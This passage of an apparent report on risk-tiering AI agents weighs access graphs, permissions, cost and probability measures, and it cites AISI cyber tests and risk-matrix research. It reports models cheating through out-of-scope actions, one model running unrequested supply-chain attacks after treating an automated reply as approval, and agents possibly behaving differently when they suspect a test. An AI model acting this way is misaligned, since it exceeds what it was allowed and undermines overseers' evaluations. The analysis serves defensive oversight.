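P(program) = 1 − ∏(1 − score / maximum).

A program with ten flaws that each score half the maximum gets a probability of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Programs with many flaws therefore all score close to 1, which is saturation at the level of a single arrow. An attacker who lacks a skill that all ten flaws require can't exploit any of them, so the true chance could be much lower. Herttuainen and colleagues had no data on the network links, so they set the chance of getting through each link to 1. The graph contained one cycle, and they counted only an attacker's first visit to each program.

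Lockheed Martin's method trains AI agents to find sequences of attacks. The best sequence has three steps, each with a 0.77 chance of success, which gives 0.77³ = 0.457 for the whole sequence. All three steps use the same flaw on the same device to get past its protection, gain privileges and run commands. Multiplying is right only if each later step still has a 0.77 chance after the earlier ones have worked. If the flaw works either for all three steps or for none, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.77.

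Herttuainen and colleagues report that both methods converged on the attack routes in the incident record. This is some evidence that the methods find plausible routes, but both used the same assumed network. One successful attack is also too little evidence to tell whether its probability beforehand was 0.46 or 0.05.

The ranking of devices was more robust than the probabilities. The researchers ran Aalto's method with two scoring systems, and the same two devices had the highest average expected impact under both. Below them, an engineering workstation rose from fifth to third, and a protective relay's expected impact went from zero to a small positive value.

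### Rates from AISI's tests

Neither attack-graph study measured how often an agent succeeds. AISI has measured this in several tests. Its results include how often agents try, how often they succeed once they try, and how often they both try and succeed.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over a simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. A full takeover requires 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed 22 on average. AISI gave the model network access and told it to attack, so the result estimates *s*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

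AISI later built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra did in all 11 runs that finished, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Other tests measured what agents did without being asked. AISI defines cheating as using a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve a task's goal. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of cyber test runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, which are both estimates of *t*.

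In September 2026, AISI tested whether models would attack software outside the scope of their task, in a simulation that included fake developers and open-source projects. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Nobody had asked for the attacks, so these rates estimate *t* × *s*.

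| Test | Model | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | *s* |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | *s* |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | *s* |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | *s* |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | *s* |
| Attempted cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | *t* |
| Attempted cheating | Mythos Preview | 7.8% | *t* |
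| Simulated out-of-scope attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | *t* × *s* |
| Simulated out-of-scope attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | *t* × *s* |
| Simulated out-of-scope attacks | GPT-5.5 | None | *t* × *s* |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rates of 6.3% and 12.6% come from different tasks and count different actions, so dividing the first by the second doesn't show that it succeeds half the time when it tries.

Samples of ten are also very small. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts runs from 7% to 65%, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at this task. The difference between 12 of 12 and no successes on Zero Energy is much more convincing.

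### Carrying a rate into another setting

A measured rate applies to a particular model, task and set of conditions. AISI switched off the models' safeguards in the Zero Energy test. The network was small and had automated protection, but no security team, cloud services or real users. A router error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, warning that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

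Some test conditions instead lead to underestimates of what models can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (units of text), so a larger budget might have raised its success rate. AISI regards the Zero Energy results as a minimum for the models' capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve that network. An assessor who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's record of no successes would have badly underestimated its successor.

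How often an agent will try an attack is even harder to infer from a test, because it depends on what the agent believes and what people tell it. According to AISI, the main limitation of its out-of-scope attack test is that models may have noticed they were in a simulation and behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A person at the company might have said no. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

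Even the ranking of two models can change from one test to another. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's statement that, in one of its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. AISI's simulation ranked the two models the other way round. Both results could be right, since a model might respect boundaries better in most situations and still be more likely to complete an elaborate attack in one kind of situation.

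Neither these tests nor the persuasion study involved a clerk who can change bank details, so the company would have to estimate its 0.05 from its own trials, for example by sending staff simulated fraudulent requests.

### Rare events

The outcomes that matter most may be too rare to measure. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a particular failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, the company would need about 30,000 runs without that failure.

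OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra at that scale, using a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still happen once in 18,000, or about once every 18 days at a company whose agents perform 1,000 tasks a day. This calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the company's own.

An assessor can instead split a rare event into more common steps, measure the probability of each, and multiply them. This needs much less data, but the errors also multiply. If the assessor overestimates each of four probabilities by a factor of two, the product is 16 times too high. Measuring the steps separately also misses any connection between them, such as when a clerk who is careless about emails is also careless about passwords.

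### Agents that choose their route

An estimate of accident risk can treat the choice of route as random. But an agent that is trying to reach an outcome, or an outsider who has hijacked it, will look for a route that works. If the Assistant picked one of its two routes at random, its chance of reaching the outcome would be 0.065. If it picked the better route, the chance would be 0.08, and if it tried both, 0.126.

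Past frequencies can therefore mislead a company about its defences. Suppose every attempt so far has come by email, and the company then blocks email to the clerk. The Assistant can still hire a contractor, so its chance of success if it tries falls only from 0.126 to 0.08, whereas an estimate based on past frequencies falls to zero.

Abraham and Nair assume that the attacker chooses the option most likely to succeed, and Lockheed Martin's agents likewise look for the best sequence. This assumption is safer than averaging over routes, but it can exaggerate the danger if the attacker doesn't know which route is best. It can also understate the danger, because an attacker whose first route fails may still have time to try another.

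### How much precision a tier needs

These problems would be fatal if a risk tier required an exact probability. A tier may need only a range, or the right order.

Suppose that the company's estimates for each route could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. With one attempt by each available route, the ranges are:

| Agent | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
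| Assistant | 0.126 | 0.04–0.35 |
| Researcher | 0.01 | 0.003–0.03 |
| Summariser | No figure | No figure |

The ranges don't overlap, so the first three agents stay in the same order. If the errors were as large as a factor of four, the Assistant's range would overlap with the Researcher's. Some errors affect the numbers more than the order. For example, if the clerk is more gullible than the company thinks, both agents' chances rise, but the Assistant probably stays ahead.

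The order depends on the agents having similar numbers of attempts. A Researcher that submits 100 independent requests has a 63% chance of success, compared with 12.6% for an Assistant that tries each route once. The company therefore has to set the number of attempts and the time period before it compares agents, and enforce that limit for the comparison to remain valid.

A range also doesn't help when there is no evidence to base it on. The Summariser writes to the clerk every day, and the clerk expects to act on what it writes, so its chance of success could be higher than the Assistant's. Without trials, the only justifiable range for the Summariser is from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which tells the reader no more than the closure's "maybe".

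## Assigning risk tiers from the measures

Even without a figure for the Summariser, the company has to decide how closely to supervise it. A risk tier can guide that decision if it meets five conditions:

- It omits no serious danger.
- It separates agents that need different treatment.
- It stays the same between reviews unless something relevant changes.
- An assessor can work it out from available facts.
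- Whoever files the agent's description cannot easily manipulate it.

No single measure meets all five criteria. The closure meets the first but rarely the second. Declared permissions do well on the third and fourth, but leave out the path through the clerk. Expected cost and probability separate agents best, but both can change with every new model, and often only the operator can supply the figures.

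### What coarse categories can get right

Much of the research on coarse risk categories concerns the risk matrix, a table with probability along one side, severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

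*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses a risk matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but each one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating and the second a high one. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Agents can repeat a small harm thousands of times a day, so tiers could misrank agents in the same way.

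Cox also worked out what a matrix needs if its ratings are to follow the actual risk, defined as probability times severity. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom category.
- Betweenness: a small increase in probability and severity cannot move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top.
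- Consistent colouring: equal risks get equal ratings, at least in the top and bottom categories.

Weak consistency already rules out a matrix with only two ratings, because a high cell can't share an edge with a low one. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, and two cells covering probabilities from 0.5 to 1 meet at a severity of 0.5. A risk with severity 0.49 and probability 1 falls in the low cell, but its value of 0.49 is higher than the value of about 0.26 for a risk in the high cell with severity 0.51 and probability 0.5.

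For a matrix with three rows, three columns and three ratings, only one arrangement meets all the conditions:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Low | Medium | High |
| Medium probability | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Low probability | Low | Low | Low |

Even this arrangement can rate a larger risk below a smaller one. If each scale has three equal parts, an outcome with the greatest possible severity and a probability of 0.3 gets a low rating, although its risk is 0.3. An outcome with 0.35 on both scales gets a medium rating for a risk of about 0.12. A company that used this matrix to assign tiers would put an agent with a 30% chance of causing the worst possible outcome in its lowest tier.

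Mistakes are more common when severe harms are rarer than mild ones, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for some such cases. Agents probably fit this pattern, because companies usually put the strongest controls on the most dangerous actions. However, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) found that the problem was limited in a real case. The data covered 12 infection hazards from blood transfusions in Canada, where severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81. Every hazard rated medium was a larger risk than those rated low, and a reversal appeared only after the researchers added artificial hazards based on the trend in the data. But the low category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, and the paper advises using a matrix to inform decisions rather than drive them.

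Categories can also distort decisions after the assessment. In *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, Cambridge's Winton Centre describes its studies, in which people tended to favour changes that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour. Highly numerate people showed this bias most. A manager might spend a limited budget moving one agent just below a tier boundary when the same money would reduce risk more elsewhere.

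### Adding severity

The measures of reach describe how an agent could bring about an outcome, but not how bad the outcome would be. Suppose the next payment to the supplier is $20,000. The Assistant can waste the $200 on its card almost at will. It has a 0.126 chance of redirecting the supplier's payment if it tries both its routes once, so the expected loss from trying is 0.126 × $20,000 = $2,520. Redirecting the payment is therefore the greater risk, even though it is less likely to happen.

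Whether the company can undo the harm also matters. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) sorts agents by their autonomy, the reversibility of their actions and their "blast radius", meaning how much they can affect when something fails. If a harm is both irreversible and larger than the company will accept, the paper argues that the agent must either lack permission for the action or pass it to a separate process that has its own authorisation and is not run by an agent. According to the paper, detecting such a harm or trying to reverse it is not enough.

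*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) has the head of the business line rate severity by scoring the maximum harm from 1 to 10, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. An agent's full score also reflects its autonomy and tools, but the number of tools alone can never raise its tier.

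Combining severity with other factors can bring saturation back. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve features, including reversibility. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious danger. But access to third-party systems scores a 3 for reach, which puts the Bookkeeper, the Researcher and the Assistant in the top tier whatever their other scores. The framework also calculates an average, but under its published rules the average never changes the tier, because a single 2 is enough to put an agent in the middle tier.

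Separate categories for small, medium and large losses can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a company reviews any agent with at least a 10% chance of causing a loss in some category. It would review an agent with an 11% chance of a small loss and no chance of anything worse, but not one with a 9% chance of each size of loss. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe this problem in weather warnings and solve it with nested categories, such as "at least a small loss" and "at least a medium loss". The second agent then has a 27% chance of at least a small loss. The forecaster rates every category and issues the highest resulting warning level.

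### The four agents compared

The next table gives each measure's result for a change to the supplier's bank details. The number of parties includes the agent. Expected cost is for the cheapest route, and probability is for an agent that tries each of its routes once.

| Agent | Declared permissions | Full closure | Steps | Required parties | Expected cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
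| Summariser | No | Maybe | 2 | 2 | No figure | No figure |
| Bookkeeper | Yes | Maybe | 1 | 1 | About $0 | Close to 1 |
| Researcher | No | Maybe | 2 | 2 | $200 | 0.01 |
| Assistant | No | Maybe | 2 | 2 | $40 | 0.126 |

The first four columns give identical results for the Researcher and the Assistant, and only the last two separate them. The gap is wider for probability than for cost because the probability column counts the contractor route as well as email. With email alone, the Assistant's probability would be 0.05, five times the Researcher's 0.01, which is the same ratio as for cost.

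The measures conflict more seriously in the Summariser's row. Its permissions make it look harmless, but its closure, steps and parties place it with the two networked agents. The last two columns have no figure for it because nobody has run trials, so an assessor who sorted the agents by cost or probability might leave it out or put it last.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below starts from the original arrangement and changes one fact. A dash means that the result stays the same.

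| Change | Declared permissions | Closure | Steps | Parties | Expected cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant's attempts become ten times cheaper | – | – | – | – | $40 → $4 | – |
| A second person must approve the Assistant's change | – | – | – | 2 → 3 | $40 → $80 or more | 0.126 → 0.0063 |
| The company splits the Bookkeeper in two | Yes → No | – | – | 1 → 2 | – | – |
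| The assessor omits the Summariser's arrow to the clerk | – | Maybe → No | 2 → no path | 2 → not possible | No figure → not possible | No figure → 0 |

When attempts become cheaper, the probability stays the same only if the assessor fixes the number of attempts. If the assessor fixes the budget, $20 pays for 100 emails instead of 10, and the chance that at least one works rises from 40% to 99.4% if the clerk judges each email independently.

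The second approver would agree to an improper change with probability 0.05, independently of the clerk, so the Assistant's chance falls to 0.126 × 0.05 = 0.0063. The count of parties rises to three, but it doesn't measure how good the new approver's judgement is. If the approver confirmed half of what the clerk entered, the probability would be 0.063, ten times higher, and the count would still be three.

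Expected cost depends on what happens after a refusal. If the Assistant can persuade the clerk and the approver separately, it spends an average of $40 on each, or $80 in total. If it has to persuade the clerk again every time the approver refuses, the average total is ($40 + $2) / 0.05 = $840. Closure and steps don't reflect the change because an ordinary graph can't represent joint requirements.

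The third change shows how an operator could manipulate a tier by splitting one agent into two. Suppose the company replaces the Bookkeeper with a Drafter, which may enter changes to bank details, and a Confirmer, which may confirm changes that somebody else has entered. Neither can change the details alone, so both get a "no" on permissions, and each appears to need a second party. But if the Confirmer accepts everything the Drafter enters, the pair is as dangerous as the Bookkeeper was. Cost and probability stay the same only if the assessor calculates them for the two agents together.

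Liu and colleagues' rule that a system of several agents takes the highest tier among them does not help here, because each agent looks harmless by itself. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn about a similar gap in testing, where agents that each pass their own tests can still cause harm together. An assessor can undo the split by treating the two agents as one party with their combined permissions, unless there is evidence that one refuses bad requests from the other.

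A missing arrow is the worst case, because every measure that uses the graph becomes wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The declared permissions don't change, but the "no" based on them was already misleading. Only a trial on the real agent could expose the mistake. For example, testers could plant a false request in the folder and see whether the clerk acts on the resulting summary.

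The effect is smaller when other routes remain. If the assessor instead forgot the Assistant's arrow to the clerk, the closure would still be "maybe" because of the contractor, but the expected cost would rise to $1,875 and the probability would fall to 0.08.

### Reachable surface, blast radius and completed effect

In its August 2026 guide for enterprises, OpenAI uses three terms that separate some of these questions:

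| Term | Meaning | For the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Whatever data, systems, actions and outside destinations are open to the agent | Its mailbox, any website, any email address and purchases up to $200 |
| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible after security controls | Leaked mail, $200 of wasted money and a redirected supplier payment |
| Maximum completed effect | The most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required | Leaked mail or wasted money, if the clerk's decision is independent |

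OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send one on its own. But the approval requirement doesn't stop it from reading sensitive records or disclosing them through another permitted path.

The maximum completed effect distinguishes the Bookkeeper, which can change the bank details without anyone's decision, from the Assistant, which needs the clerk's decision. This measure is similar to the list in *AuthorityLens* of outcomes that need only one party, but it also accounts for severity by including only the worst outcome.

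It is unclear what counts as an "independent" decision. The clerk's decision is independent in the sense that the clerk can refuse the Assistant's request. But the Assistant may have supplied all the information the clerk relies on, including a forged message from the supplier. If that makes the decision dependent, the redirected payment belongs in the Assistant's maximum completed effect too. The decision would be much easier to call independent if the clerk telephoned the supplier on a known number before making a change. OpenAI tells teams to look for a boundary that holds even if the agent is mistaken or manipulated, which favours this stricter reading of "independent".

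### A combined procedure

The following procedure is original to this report. No standard prescribes it, and nobody has tested it. It uses each measure only for the kinds of conclusions that measure can support.

The company first agrees on a short list of serious outcomes. Somebody other than the agent's operator rates their severity. If an outcome is irreversible and worse than the company is willing to accept, no agent receives permission to cause it. For each serious outcome, an assessor who does not work for the operator then takes these steps:

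1. Use the closure to certify isolation. If a complete access graph has no path from the agent to the outcome, the agent is in Tier 1.
2. Use declared permissions to set a minimum. If the agent's own permissions are enough to cause the outcome, it is in Tier 4. Any other agent with a path starts in Tier 2.
3. Use required parties and cost to raise the tier. An agent moves from Tier 2 to Tier 3 if it needs only one other party and the expected cost is below $100. If nobody can estimate the cost, the assessor treats it as below $100.
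4. Use probability only where somebody has measured it, for the agent's current model and in similar conditions. The measured rate then replaces the cost in step 3, and counts against the agent if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is 2% or more.

An agent's final tier is the highest it gets for any outcome. The list of outcomes has to stay short because each extra one gives every agent another chance to reach a high tier. The thresholds are invented, but they are consistent with each other, since at $2 per attempt a 2% success rate means an expected cost of $100 per success. A company should set its own thresholds before it sees which agents they affect.

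For the bank details, the Bookkeeper is in Tier 4, the Assistant in Tier 3 and the Researcher in Tier 2. The Summariser is in Tier 3 because it needs only the clerk's help, and nobody knows how hard that would be to get. Lowering the upper limit on its success rate to 2% would take about 150 trials without a success, and the clerk might notice the tests well before the end. The company could more easily send the clerk only the number of overdue invoices, which would put the Summariser in Tier 1.

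The procedure satisfies a version of Cox's weak consistency. If the graph is complete, a Tier 1 agent has no chance of causing the outcome, so it always poses less risk than a Tier 4 agent. The middle tiers have no such guarantee, because a Tier 3 agent that often tries to cause harm can be more dangerous than a Tier 4 agent that almost never does.

Three of the four changes would have sensible results. Cheaper attempts would cut the Researcher's expected cost to $20 and move the Researcher to Tier 3. A second approver for every change would move the Bookkeeper to Tier 3 and the Assistant to Tier 2, because the Assistant would then need two other people. The assessor should count the approver only if there is evidence, for example from planted errors, that this person catches bad requests. Splitting the Bookkeeper would change nothing if the assessor treated the two parts as one agent.

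The missing arrow would still put the Summariser in Tier 1, a serious mistake that no later step would correct. Step 1 therefore needs the most careful check, and few agents should pass it.

### When to reassess

Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent when its capabilities, tools or deployment context change. OpenAI also recommends reassessment when the agent's data access, autonomy or the environment it runs in changes. Providers can update a model without the company that uses it doing anything, so Narayanan and Nagaraj's system regularly checks with the provider for a new version.

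These triggers mostly concern the agent itself. The combined procedure also depends on other people and programs, so the company should reassess an agent when:

- somebody who receives its output gains or loses the right to cause a serious outcome
- another agent starts acting on its output
- a new model makes attempts cheaper or more persuasive, including a public model that outsiders could use to help
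- an incident or near miss reveals a path that the graph omitted.

If the company gives a junior employee the right to edit supplier records, every agent that writes to that employee may need a new tier, even though nothing in those agents' settings has changed. This is easy to overlook, so the company could have its access-control system notify the assessor whenever somebody gains such a right.

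### More inputs, more discretion

The strongest objection to combining measures is that every extra input gives someone another way to adjust the result. Banking provides good evidence. From 2007, German banks could use their own risk models to determine how much capital they had to hold against loans. Regulators approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years two banks could lend to the same firm and estimate its chance of default, while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

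In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared such estimates for the same firm in the same year. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22–29% lower than those that did not. If the rules had used actual default rates, the required capital for loans under the new approach would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher. Banks charged more interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the risk. The mismatch between capital requirements and actual losses was larger under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs.

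This did not require anyone to falsify a figure. Behn and colleagues found no significant fall in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new rules. The underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform. They think the new incentives affected how well the models performed, but acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

An operator who wanted the Assistant in Tier 2 would be similarly tempted to underestimate how often emails succeed. Lowering the estimate from 5% to 1.9% would raise the expected cost from $40 to about $105, just above the threshold. Without a trial, nobody could show that the lower estimate was wrong.

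An assessor who does not work for the operator makes the estimates, and a missing figure counts against the agent, so the operator gains nothing by withholding data. But the assessor still chooses where to draw arrows and who counts as a separate party, and may depend on the operator for information about both.

Behn and colleagues cite Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that coarser rules can work better than sophisticated ones when enforcement is difficult. A company with no independent assessor should probably use coarser rules. It could skip steps 3 and 4 and put every agent between Tier 1 and Tier 4 in Tier 3. The Researcher would then get more supervision than it may need, but no operator could lower an agent's tier with a convenient estimate. Someone outside the operator's team would still need to check the graph before the company accepted any claim of isolation.
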